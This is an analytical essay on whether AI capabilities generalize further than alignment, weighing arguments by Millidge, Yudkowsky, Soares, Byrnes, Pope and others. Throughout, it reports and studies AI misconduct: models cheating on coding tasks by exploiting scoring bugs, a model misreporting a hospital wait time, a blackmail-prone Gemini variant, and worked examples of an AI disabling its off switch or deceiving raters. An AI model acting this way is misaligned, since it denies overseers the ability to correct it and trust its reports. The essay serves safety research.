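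A better test is whether a small reward model can guide a larger policy. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), a reward model called POLAR, with 1.8 billion weights, guided the training of a language model with 8 billion. The language model's score on Arena-Hard, a chatbot test with an AI grader, rose from 42 to 53. When a reward model with 72 billion weights guided the training instead, the score fell to 39. Larger reward models beat POLAR on some other tests, but its success still supports Millidge.

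However, POLAR had its own pretraining, so it is not a good example of a reward model that took little effort. Effort also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will generalize. *RM-OPD* (2026) describes a reward model that combines the skills of three specialists. On ordinary chat, which was outside the specialists' subjects, it was right 61% of the time, while the model it started from was right 59% of the time.

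Millidge also argues that uncertainty is easier to handle in values than in action. If an agent is unsure whether an outcome is good, it can assume that the outcome is bad and will generally do fine. An agent trying to get something done can't be so simple, because it has to explore and guard against surprises in just the right way. A cautious agent might use the rule

cautious score = estimated utility − 2 × uncertainty.

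Suppose an AI scores each plan by subtracting twice its uncertainty from its estimated utility. A familiar plan with an estimated utility of 6 and an uncertainty of 1 scores 4. A strange plan with an estimated utility of 9 and an uncertainty of 4 scores 1, so the AI chooses the familiar plan. But if the reward model is overconfident and puts the strange plan's uncertainty at 1, the strange plan scores 7 and the AI chooses it instead.

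The method therefore works only if a reward model can detect when it is judging something too unlike its training data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, gives some hope of this, since reward models' scores vary more on subjects outside their training, which developers could treat as a warning. But accuracy can drop easily. In one experiment described in the survey, replacing some of the words in the answers with random ones lowered it from 72% to 66%. Caution also becomes more limiting as an AI improves itself, because the more it invents, the more of its options are unfamiliar. If it assumes the worst about all of them, it will be of little use, and its developers would be tempted to make it less cautious.

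### Is judging easier than producing?

Millidge also argues that judging something is generally easier than producing it. Checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, while solving one may take an hour. Similarly, it is fairly easy to tell whether an imagined situation would be good, and much harder to work out how to bring it about.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes this gap to the computation that search requires, since anyone who can check solutions can also produce them by proposing candidates and testing each one. Whether some clever method can always avoid that search is the P versus NP question, which is still open. *The Future of Facts* (2026) lists several forms of the gap that have little to do with search, including the difference between recognizing a name and recalling it, and the ability of language models to prefer a stronger model's answer to their own without being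 able to match it.

The gap between checking and solving appears even in difficult work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to open-ended problems in advanced mathematics and then checked their own steps, with human experts' judgments as the standard. Their checking was more accurate than their solving on all but a few problems. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both, so the models were catching some of their own mistakes.

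But most questions of value, unlike steps in a mathematical proof, can't be checked against a standard that is independent of people's opinions. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* points out, the checker here is only an approximate judge of quality, so using it to choose answers makes them better on average but doesn't guarantee that any of them is right. A longer search can then find more answers that the checker wrongly rates highly.

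Steven Byrnes discusses the same limit in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate about whether AI's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment. Proof-checking software gives AI unlimited perfect judgements in formal mathematics, but nothing comparable exists for moral philosophy, economics or deciding how to use advanced AI safely. Byrnes argues that people manage without such a checker because they can often tell whether ideas make sense, and they get better at this with practice. An AI might learn to do the same, but it would have to develop this ability too, so this is no reason to expect its judgement to be ahead of its other abilities.

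Judging a proposal is also easier when it describes the outcome rather than the steps that lead there. Byrnes restates Millidge's case with the example of an artificial plague. Byrnes doesn't know how to make one, but he is certainly against it, so people can give an AI preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. This works because "a plague" already describes the outcome. If an AI instead presents a list of 400 chemical steps, someone needs the expertise to work out what the steps would produce before they can object.

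In the planning agent's formula, u(W(s, p)), the world model W predicts the future and the utility function u only has to score it. Millidge's argument is therefore strongest when an AI judges its own plans, and much weaker when people judge the plans of an AI that knows more than they do.

Millidge sees the same pattern in human life. He writes that almost all human problems come from not knowing what we want or being unable to get it, and very few from mistaking bad situations for good ones. Far more people criticize than achieve. But criticism is easy whether or not it is correct, and not knowing what one wants is itself a problem with values. Byrnes also gives a counterexample. He thinks some scientists study dangerous viruses in ways whose risk of a catastrophic leak far outweighs the benefits. Governments allow this research, and often fund it, because of poor judgement rather than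 a lack of power to stop it.

Millidge took the struggles of AI agents in 2024 as further evidence that acting in the world is harder than understanding values. That evidence is weaker now, because OpenAI's automated research intern can already do tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. The gap between acting and understanding values existed because agents were weak, so it will shrink as they improve.

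### Knowing human values and having them

Millidge's remaining reason is that children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it. A toddler who screams for chocolate before dinner fits this description, but her values are not the ones her parents wanted her to have. An AI that developed strong preferences early might likewise have the wrong ones.

AI systems have an advantage over toddlers because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. People often discuss values, so Millidge expects an AI to learn about them with almost no extra training while it learns about the world. He thinks language models already tell ethical situations from unethical ones about as well as people do.

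However, an AI can understand human values without acting on them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that cheated on programming tasks, for example by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. When METR asked them about it, the models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users didn't want it.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, used 248 short scenarios to measure the gap between what a model judges to be right and what it does. In one of them, Dana works in a hospital office. The average emergency room wait is 38 minutes, but the hospital gets a bonus if the figure is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, consistently judged that Dana should report 38 minutes. When the prompt put the model itself in Dana's position, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

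In about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening, OLMo-3 took an action it had judged to be wrong. It did so less often when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure from the story. Comparing its judgements with its actions is slightly unfair, because the model could reason before it judged but had to act by giving a single letter. Letting it think about the stakes before acting narrowed the gap between the two. But thinking mainly moved it toward whatever rule the scenario stated, even when following the rule would hurt someone else.

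The most important result for Millidge's argument comes from two other assistants, one trained by Meta and one by the research institute Ai2, both from the same Llama-3.1 weights. Meta's assistant acted against its own judgement, while Ai2's showed no detectable gap between judgement and action. Both had the same architecture and had learnt from the same original text, so the difference must have come from the later training. Premise 3 is consistent with this only if "training" includes those later stages, and then a shared architecture tells us much less about whether an AI will act on its values. The result is also good news, because it means developers can reduce the gap by changing the later training.

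All of these models were small and chose from a list of options. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gap between what models know and what they do widens sharply when they work as autonomous agents.

Understanding good values may still make an AI more likely to have them. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith observes that today's AIs have to grasp ideas such as honesty and harmlessness very early. An AI could understand these ideas without caring about them, but its motivations are more likely to form around them if they are present early on.

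Byrnes thinks the two sides are largely talking about different things. The optimists are saying that a robust motivation to be helpful or obedient can guide an AI in a very wide range of situations. The pessimists doubt that the motivation would be robust in an AI that keeps changing its own ideas and discovering new options.

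## Why do critics expect capabilities to generalize further?

Most of Millidge's critics accept that an advanced AI will learn its values and may well store them in the same kind of network as its skills. They dispute premise 2, which says that values and skills come from the same kind of training. The training algorithm may be the same, but they think it gets good information about how to be skilled and poor information about what to want.

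Most critics who say that "capabilities generalize further than alignment" mean that an AI may learn the wrong goal in training. If developers train an AI on enough varied tasks, it will become generally skilled, because little besides general skill does well on all of them. It will also learn a goal that looked like the intended one during training, and that goal may carry over to new situations perfectly well. So Millidge could be right that a utility function generalizes as far as the network's other abilities, and the developers could still end up with the wrong function. The slogan is slightly misleading because it sounds as if an honest AI would become dishonest in unfamiliar situations.

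### Reality corrects beliefs but not goals

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. The list comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group he and Soares are associated with. In his phrase, reality "hits back" at a wrong belief. Suppose two theories of steel agree about every load up to 10 tonnes, the heaviest anyone has tested. At 20 tonnes, one theory predicts that a bridge will hold and the other predicts that it will fall. Driving a 20-tonne lorry onto the bridge will show which theory is wrong.

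Suppose the goals "help the user" and "get the user to say you helped" lead to the same behavior throughout training. They lead to different behavior when the AI finds a way to get a good rating for work it never did. An AI with the second goal takes the rating, and nothing that happens next shows it that it has the wrong goal, because all its predictions were accurate. If it considers whether to keep the goal, it will judge by that same goal and probably keep it. Yudkowsky thinks that an agent would endorse many possible goals on reflection in this way, but that there is roughly one right answer to what the world is like. He adds that the methods for finding that answer have a fairly simple core, which works almost everywhere, and that alignment has no such core for training to find.

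An obvious reply is that people can do the hitting back. Raters mark the AI's answers, and their marks do push it toward what people want. The reward models in the previous section learnt something useful from such judgements, and some of it carried over to new subjects. But human judgements differ from bridges in a way that more data won't fix. Suppose a rater's score for an answer x is

h(x) = u(x) + b(x) + noise,

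where u is the answer's true worth and b is a bias that raters share. A reward model that minimizes its squared error over a great many ratings will end up close to u(x) + b(x). The noise averages out and the bias stays. If raters give flattering answers two extra points, an honest answer worth 7 scores 7 and a flattering answer worth 6 scores 8. A more capable reward model will reproduce this mistake more faithfully. Yudkowsky makes the same point in words: raters' errors are regular, so the best predictor of human ratings is one that predicts the errors too.

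A world model also learns from faulty instruments, but other observations will contradict a faulty thermometer. Developers can similarly check quick ratings against slower, more careful ones, so the difference is one of degree for questions that people can judge carefully. The difference becomes much larger when the AI knows more than the raters, because it can then raise its score by deceiving them, which it can't do when the feedback comes from a physical test such as whether a bridge holds.

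The reply works better for knowledge of values than for values themselves. What people want is a fact about the world. An AI that misjudges what people will object to makes false predictions, and feedback from the world corrects these like any others. The feedback asymmetry therefore gives no reason to expect an AI to misunderstand human values. It applies to whether the AI acts on that understanding, which OLMo-3 failed to do in the hospital scenario.

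Some skills are also hard to check against reality. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes imagines a cynic who claims that economics, military strategy, law and running a business have made almost no progress in fifty years because nobody can check the answers. Byrnes thinks this is far too strong but partly true. If learning generalizes because of good feedback, an AI's skill in such fields should lag behind its skill in programming, and might lag as much as its values do.

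In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that current AIs are safe in large part because they are weak at conceptual reasoning, the kind needed where one can neither run an experiment nor write a proof. On this account, today's AIs are already somewhat misaligned, and this weakness does much to stop them from scheming, or secretly pursuing their own goals while appearing to cooperate. This protection could vanish quickly, since some researchers want to make AIs better at conceptual reasoning so that they can help with safety research.

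### The free parameter

Soares reached the same conclusion in a 2022 essay by considering what training tends to find. Very different tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and plan well. He therefore compares general skill to an "attractor well", a low point that systems slide into from many starting positions. But systems that reach the same general skill can still have different goals. In the planning agent's formula, u(W(s, p)), almost any other function could replace u without changing the world model W or the search for plans. Nearly every task pushes W toward the truth, but only the developers' own signal pushes u toward what they intended.

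Soares expects that at some point an AI will generalize so well that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats, and that its alignment will then turn out to have been shallow. This is the "sharp left turn". He thinks that AI will fail in this way by default and that hardly anyone was working on the problem, but he does not think it is beyond human ability.

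He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. It also answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the AI still avoids convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but it starts trying to avoid shutdown.

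Soares blames instrumental incentives, which are reasons to do something because it helps with almost any goal. Staying switched on is the standard example: whatever an AI wants coffee for, it can't fetch the coffee once someone has turned it off. Suppose training has given an AI a fixed aversion, c, to disabling its off switch. Let q be the chance that the operators will use the switch, and V the value, by the AI's lights, of what it could achieve by staying on. It disables the switch if

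q · V > c.

With q at 20%, V at 100 and c at 30, the AI's expected loss from leaving the switch alone is 20. This is less than c, so the AI leaves it alone. A more capable successor with the same goal and aversion might be able to achieve something worth 1,000. Its expected loss would then be 200, so it would disable the switch, even though the earlier version would have passed every test.

The example assumes that the AI gives accepting shutdown a fixed value and weighs it against its other goals. Developers would prefer an AI that accepts shutdown whatever the trade-off, but according to Yudkowsky, researchers at MIRI looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts shutdown without seeking it, and never found one. If the agent values shutdown less than carrying on, it has a reason to block the switch. If it values shutdown more, it has a reason to get someone to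 press the switch. If it values the two equally, it has no reason to keep the switch working. Yudkowsky compares training an AI to accept shutdown to teaching a system that understands arithmetic to make an exception for 222 + 222 and answer 555. The system might learn to do so in training, but he expects the exception to break on unfamiliar problems.

That comparison is too strong for the evidence. Anyone who believes 222 + 222 = 555 will run into contradictions, but an agent that accepts shutdown isn't mistaken about anything. It only gives up something a pure maximizer would keep. Thornley showed that an agent can avoid exploitation without ranking every pair of options, so good reasoning alone doesn't force it to decide how much the off switch is worth. The inequality also describes a language model poorly if the model's values are only dispositions, with no single V behind them. Soares's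 argument is most convincing for an AI that plans over long periods toward a definite result, and developers have strong commercial reasons to build such an AI.

Carlsmith gives a different reply in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He argues that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. This is a much easier standard to meet, because the AI's goals can vary widely and don't have to be good in every situation or even resemble human ones. But a self-improving AI will keep adding to the inputs that matter, and developers would have to know in advance which ones it would encounter.

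### Do trained actions spread to similar ones?

The word "free" suggests that an AI's goal is more or less a matter of luck. Another reply to Soares is that even if training has no general tendency to produce honesty, rewarding an honest act makes similar acts more likely. An AI that has learnt to tell the truth to customers, colleagues and patients will probably tell the truth to a judge, even if no judge appeared in its training.

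This is true, though the examples a network treats as similar can be quite different from those its developers would. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learnt from example answers written by another model, its teacher, and had picked up odd traits, including confusion about the date and a readiness to commit blackmail in a highly contrived test. The natural remedy is to delete the examples responsible. For some small sets of prompts, though, deleting them did not remove the traits, while having a different teacher write the answers removed both. The original teacher's other answers were still passing on something about it, and the researchers don't yet know exactly what.

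Qureshi's 2026 interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans includes a stranger case, in which a model was trained on harmless-looking facts about someone's preferences, such as a favourite soup and a favourite composer. The preferences were Adolf Hitler's, and after training the model began to identify itself as Hitler. The training data would have passed a thorough safety audit. Evans and his team have also considered whether good behavior might spread as easily.

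These results count against the idea that a goal is a free parameter, since the models' behavior clearly depended on what they learned from. They count at least as strongly against the hope of predicting that behavior by reading the training data. So the reply succeeds against Soares's view that nothing pulls an AI's goal in any particular direction, but it doesn't establish that the pull is in the intended direction.

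If trained behavior spreads mainly to similar cases, developers can try to cover more cases. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests training AIs in a wider range of contexts and on more kinds of decisions, including whether to evade human control, how to run the world if the chance arose, and how to think about their own goals. OpenMind's AI, for example, had practised leaving a game but had never faced a realistic chance to escape. The essay warns that such training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. If an AI can tell that its chance to run the world is fake, it may learn only how to behave in simulations.

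### What lowers the training loss

An essay from the company Goodfire AI begins with the puzzle of why a process as messy as real training produces capable AIs at all. Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how badly a model's outputs do. Developers seldom know exactly what their loss measures, because labels contain mistakes, programs have bugs, and tasks have shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

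According to the essay, capabilities generalize further because general skill lowers almost any loss. Suppose developers mean to train a model on weather records but accidentally give it the Spanish Wikipedia. The model will be worse at weather than they hoped, but it will still know more than before. Even learning to cheat a well-made grader takes cleverness and persistence. Developers can therefore make a model more skilled even when its training doesn't teach quite what they intended.

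Alignment is a narrow target, and a perfectly aligned AI might do worse in training. An AI with something like human empathy, working through ten million calculus problems, might spend a little effort wondering whether this was the best use of its time. An AI with a stranger, more single-minded goal would get slightly more problems right, and training would favor it. Similarly, if raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, a sincere AI will score lower than one that tells them what they like to hear.

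This argument goes further than Yudkowsky's. In his version, training favors neither the intended goal nor the accidental one, because both produce the same behavior in training. Here, training favors the accidental goal even before the AI encounters unfamiliar situations. If that is right, training selects for skill and often selects against the intended values, so premise 2 is false in the sense Millidge needs.

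How much this matters depends on the size of the penalty. Training starts from a model that already has concepts of honesty and kindness, improves it in small steps, and stops before reaching the lowest possible loss, so a goal that lowers the score only slightly might survive for a long time. Developers can also reward sincerity once they notice that they have been rewarding agreeableness. But the critics have a point about where training is heading, because developers now do more of it on long tasks that give an AI a lot of freedom, and it is harder to guess which goals would score best on these tasks.

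Researchers are starting to measure such pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for quantifying the pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Apollo Research and its collaborators checked the framework on several models and training pipelines. Soares's picture suggests looking for a pressure toward wanting a high score, which helps on every training task. The variety that makes an AI generally skilled might therefore also make it generally interested in its score. That would be a problem for the proposal to broaden alignment training too, unless the added cases include some in which the highest-scoring action visibly differs from the right one, and developers reward the right one.

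### Repairing skills but not values

The arguments so far concern what an AI learns during training. The Goodfire essay also considers what happens afterwards, when the AI notices its own faults. Suppose a model has learned a false rule in training, that the answers to problems with logarithms nearly always begin with the digit 2. It later uses one of these answers in a program that models a suspension bridge in a storm, and the program works badly. The model traces the error to the logarithm and tries again, ignoring the rule, without a trainer having to step in. A model with a few flaws in its skills will tend to remove them, so long as it can still think clearly enough to see that something has gone wrong.

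Suppose the same model was also meant to learn to value niceness, but its raters responded well to flattery, so it came to value seeming nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. If it later notices the desire to make people dependent, it might remove that desire, remove the niceness, or combine the two into some new trait. It will choose using the desires it already has. Any competent engineer would have seen the mistake from the failed bridge program, but the model has no similar test for this choice.

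For recursive self-improvement, this looks like the most serious of the critics' arguments. Self-improvement consists largely of finding and fixing faults, and on this argument an AI fixes faults in its skills but has no particular reason to fix faults in its values. The argument also doesn't dispute Millidge's premises. Values and skills could generalize equally well from the original training and still drift apart later, because only the skills would keep being corrected.

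A good reply is that an AI might want to have the values its makers intended. It would then see its taste for making people dependent as a fault, just like the false rule about logarithms. The Goodfire essay answers that developers would first have to get this desire into the AI, cleanly enough for it to dominate the others. A simple model shows how much that would achieve. Let e be the gap between the AI's values and the intended ones, and let d be the error in the AI's idea of what its makers intended. If the AI closes a fraction k of the distance in each round of self-correction, then

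eₜ₊₁ = (1 − k) · eₜ + k · d.

If the AI has no desire to match its makers' intentions, k is 0 and the gap never changes. If the gap starts at 10, with k at 0.5 and d at 1, it falls to about 1.3 after five rounds and keeps approaching 1. In this second case, the developers only had to get the desire to match their intentions right, because the AI then used its growing knowledge of people to correct its other values. Since the AI can test its beliefs about people against reality, d may even shrink as it becomes more capable.

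Critics have good reason to doubt that it would go so smoothly. An AI that wanted its makers' approval would look much the same in training as one that wanted to match their intentions. But the approval-seeking AI's d would stay large, and each round of self-correction would bring it closer to the wrong target. Soares would add that k may not last, since an AI with plans of its own has an incentive to stop accepting changes to its goals. Even so, this reply is the most promising, because it replaces the job of instilling every human value with a much smaller one.

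### An AI that changes its own situation

Byrnes explains where the unfamiliar situations would come from. He describes open-ended progress as a loop of generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that later ideas can build on earlier ones. Through this loop, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new training data.

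The alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued that an AI's need for real-world data would limit how fast it could do this. Byrnes disagrees, arguing that some scientists have always made far more progress than others from the same amount of measurement because they had better hunches about what to measure and what it meant. He adds that the data often already exist in published papers that nobody has analysed well.

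Each round of self-improvement gives an AI options and concepts that didn't exist when its developers tested it, so the AI causes its own distribution shift. Its way of learning still works after the shift, since the scientific method works as well in modern biotechnology as it did in seventeenth-century physics. Its values also have to cover the new options, but no experiment can show whether an option is good. Millidge's premise 1 holds only if the AI keeps learning its values for as long as its concepts keep changing. On Byrnes's account, the AI can keep learning facts by itself, but it needs a teacher to keep learning what people value.

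An optimist might answer that an AI designing proteins would apply its inventiveness to proteins, not to finding new ways to satisfy its own desires. Soares argues that inventive work requires an AI to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider its goals. Byrnes isn't sure it does, and regards this step as neither safe by default nor doomed. People could also stay involved by giving their opinion of each new option, though Byrnes doubts this arrangement will last.

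He mentions another possible solution, in which developers give AIs social and moral drives that people are happy with, then accept whatever the AIs come to want after learning and reflection, as people already do with the next generation of humans. But this changes the definition of success, because developers would give up some of their intentions for the AI's values instead of making the AI keep to them.

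In his 2025 review, Byrnes judged that the AI models then available to the public barely had the last two parts of the loop. A chatbot could often tell that an idea made no sense, but it couldn't remove the idea from its permanent knowledge. AI has since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, where a proof checker can select the valid proofs. The inflated results in Epoch AI's test of AI research suggest that selection is still weak elsewhere.

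### Would gradual progress help?

The sharp left turn could happen without recursive self-improvement. Soares treats self-improvement as one possible route, and points out that humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. The turn also doesn't have to be sudden. Byrnes uses the term for the arrival of open-ended learning, and would bet on a transition longer than a single training run.

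A commenter on Byrnes's review finds the slow pace of scaling reassuring. If each model is only 10% more capable than the last, the alignment methods that worked on one will probably work on the next, and developers can add whatever was missing to the training data. The commenter cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the compute needed for a language model's initial training grows as the 20th power of the desired accuracy, so doubling the accuracy takes about a million times the compute. But the commenter concedes that recursive self-improvement could overturn this argument.

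Byrnes replied that open-ended learning is separate from scaling. People have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons in 100,000 years with much the same brains. Capabilities have also jumped before. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) note in *The Problem* that within a year AI went from never winning a match against the worst professional Go players to never losing one against the best. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so it is a poor guide to fields where success is harder to recognize.

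In the off-switch example, gradual progress wouldn't warn people of the failure, but it could help them recover from it. With q at 20% and c at 30, the AI disables the switch once V passes 150. If V starts at 100 and grows by 10% with each generation, the next four versions pass their tests by leaving the switch alone, and the fifth disables it. The fifth version is only slightly more capable than the fourth, so people would have a fair chance of stopping it and learning from the failure, unless it could hide what it was doing. Yudkowsky expects this kind of deception to appear only in fairly capable systems, and many other problems to appear even later.

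This makes the thesis hard to test in advance. evhub (2025) judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. That post, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, was adapted from a document for Anthropic staff. In 2022, Soares said that good answers to moral questions would be little evidence against him, because he expected AIs to give them before a sharp left turn. He thought he might change his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without such a turn, but he couldn't say in advance what they were. Without a stated threshold, neither side can say how much several years of good behavior should count.

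The claim about self-repair is easier to test. Researchers could train a model with one known flaw in its skills and one in its values, let it revise itself without help, and see which flaws remained. They could then repeat this with a model whose trained goal is to have the values its developers intended.

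## What does human evolution show about values under fast-growing ability?

When Soares described the sharp left turn in 2022, he could point to only one historical case of general intelligence emerging, that of humans. Natural selection favors organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism gets into the next generation through its own offspring and the relatives it helps. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, without knowing what fitness was. Humans eventually worked it out but, as Soares points out, they didn't then start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about genetic fitness.

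Humans became able to reach the moon, although evolution never selected for skill at rocket engineering. Meanwhile, what people wanted diverged from what spread their genes. This looks like a real example of the free-parameter argument, that skills converge but goals don't have to. Soares also denies that understanding the goal better would have helped. Chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to think that an enhanced chimpanzee that learned about genetic fitness would be more willing than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger.

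### What the analogy claims

Soares separates a modest claim from a strong one in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). The modest claim is that people don't aim at genetic fitness and regularly trade it for other things. He imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that serves your genes better, even making up for any loss of attractiveness to mates. Someone who wanted only fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse, and he expects his readers would too. Byrnes has a simpler test. If people wanted fitness, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

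Few scientists would dispute the modest claim. A commenter on Soares's essay notes that in the late 1980s the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rejected fitness maximization as an account of decision-making. In their view, animals have many separate adaptations, for tasks such as finding food and choosing mates, that tended to raise fitness where they evolved.

The strong claim is that if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Soares argues that small mismatches grow as a system optimizes harder. Most parents would still love their children if the children replaced their genomes with silicon, so even parental love, which seems close to fitness, would diverge from it under enough technological change. But the human case directly supports only the modest claim. The strong claim also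 depends on how hard the AI optimizes and how close its goals were to goodness to begin with.

### Did humans fail by evolution's standard?

*Evolution Solved Alignment* (Cannell, 2023) counts the same history as a success. Jacob Cannell estimates that humans have over 10,000 times as many copies of their genes as a typical great ape species. He thinks critics who focus on condoms are faulting one detail of a design that achieved a record result. He adds that if intelligence usually made species stop reproducing, there should be traces of others that became clever and died out, such as the ruins of elephant cities. The lack of such ruins is weak evidence, though, because we also wouldn't find any if no other species had ever become clever enough to build.

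Katja Grace uses an even broader standard in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024). She argues that selection in the widest sense favors whatever tends to exist, whether or not it has genes. By this standard, humanity could be doing extremely well because it may spread through the galaxies, though there is a large risk that it will destroy itself first.

Critics reply that selection doesn't reward total numbers or survival. It rewards genes that become more common relative to their rivals. TekhneMakre, a pseudonymous critic of Cannell, illustrates this with a gene that helps its carriers but harms the species. Suppose each individual has one parent, and let p be the share of the population that carries the gene:

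offspring per non-carrier = 1.2 × (1 − 0.3p)

offspring per carrier = 1.1 × 1.2 × (1 − 0.3p)

Carriers of the gene always leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene spreads. While it is rare, everyone leaves more than one offspring and the population grows. Once everyone carries it, each individual leaves about 0.92 offspring and the species shrinks toward extinction. Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups, and that groups ruined by such genes disappear. TekhneMakre agrees that this happens but thinks that nearly all of human design came from competition within the species.

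A more damaging reply to both Cannell and Grace is that survival and power are useful for almost any goal, so a species that cared nothing for its genes might still multiply for a while as a side effect of pursuing what it did care about. If multiplying counted as success, an AI that ignored its makers' wishes and spread across the galaxy would count as a success too. But developers want an AI to do what they intended, and how far it spreads doesn't measure that.

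Cannell's argument also relies on there being many humans. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with TekhneMakre, he says that a population can be well aligned even if nearly every member is not, because individual departures average out. He accepts that this protection would disappear if the first highly capable AI suddenly took over the world, which he considers unlikely. He compares that scenario to one medieval person gaining magical control of everything, and gives a 50% to 90% chance that the result would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness. Recursive self-improvement could similarly remove the protection even with many AIs, since a million systems descended from one model may all share its faults.

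Kaj Sotala doubts that genetic fitness was ever the target of evolution. On his account, which Byrnes discusses, fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait. For example, when soot darkened English trees, birds ate more of the pale peppered moths, so selection favored dark wings. Selection likewise favored a taste for sweet food, a desire for sex and a love of children in humans, and people have kept all of these traits through an enormous growth in ability.

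TekhneMakre came to agree that evolution isn't the sort of thing that has a utility function, so the phrase "misaligned with evolution" makes little sense. He kept a weaker version of the analogy, in which a process selects strongly for one thing and produces a mind that tries to do another. Soares accepts that evolution never wanted anything, but this doesn't reassure him, because an AI might likewise decide that human wishes were too incoherent to count.

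Sotala's account is still more useful for AI, because it predicts which traits will last. Developers reward particular behavior, such as answers that raters like, and hope that it reflects a purpose, such as helping people. If AI resembles humans in this respect, it will still like high ratings after its abilities have changed greatly, but it may never have acquired the purpose behind them.

### How far AI training resembles evolution

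In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that we should not expect AI to repeat either the human leap in ability or the gap in values. He attributes the leap to culture. Animals learn throughout their lives, but lose nearly all of that learning when they die. If a brain makes two learning updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning passes into culture, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

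Human abilities therefore grew quickly once people could pass on what they learned instead of losing it. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep what it learns. Pope says that to recreate the human leap, they would have to give an inner learner billions of times more optimization than they give the outer process meant to shape it, then leave it unsupervised. Byrnes thinks this explanation of the human leap is incomplete because it covers how people pass on ideas but not how they select good ones and build on them.

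Pope argues that each person learns from scratch, so an ancient hunter and a modern office worker are the products of two different training runs, not one mind trained on the savanna and then deployed in a city. A child who grows up with ice cream learns to love it because her innate reward system responds to sugar and fat. Her love of ice cream isn't a failure to generalize in the usual sense, which is a finished mind behaving differently in a new place.

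That is a good objection to using evolution as a model of what happens when developers release a trained AI. It is less reassuring about self-improvement, because a successor is often a new system trained on data that its predecessor chose or wrote, much as a modern child learns in a world that earlier generations built. The Gemini model that picked up odd traits from its teacher's answers also had a kind of cultural inheritance.

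Pope accepts that AI progress could still become very fast, either because AIs do AI research or because they seek out their own training data. He considers the second route riskier, since strange feedback loops could carry an AI away from human values. But he expects a smaller jump from either than the one humans made, and he thinks developers can test both in advance. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz objects that humans made their leap through these same mechanisms. He is right that they are similar in kind, since in each case one generation learns from the previous generation's output. Pope's argument for a smaller jump still stands, because AI training does not waste learning on the scale that humans did before culture let them pass it on.

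Pope concludes that forecasts about AI shouldn't use evolution at all, even as an illustration. He compares it to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers would learn nothing from that company's exploding cars. Mowshowitz answers that this standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases. It seems fairer to discard only the parts of the human case that depend on evolution's peculiar wastefulness. Humans also have fixed drives and now face options that didn't exist when those drives formed, and that part doesn't depend on the wastefulness.

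### A narrow channel

Millidge finds the human case encouraging because evolution achieved some alignment with crude methods. In his 2022 essay, also published that year as *AGI will have learnt reward models*, he calls humans "moderately aligned" with genetic fitness. They care about their children, and even in countries with low birth rates many want more children than they have. Evolution produced this alignment by blind search, with only a few bits of information per generation about what had worked and no control over what each brain learned from. It also had to act through a genome that holds very little information compared with an adult brain.

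The genome can't simply contain an instruction to value fitness. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the brain as a large learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, which is a relatively fixed set of rules that evolved. Most of a person's concepts form in the learning subsystem during life. The researcher who writes as TurnTrout argues that the genome can't directly address the vast majority of these concepts, so it can't attach a desire to them.

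Developers have an advantage over evolution, because a language model has a concept of honesty before they start rewarding honest answers. But lacking a concept of genetic fitness doesn't fully explain why humans didn't come to value it. People have always known what grandchildren are, and very few have made it their main aim to have as many as possible.

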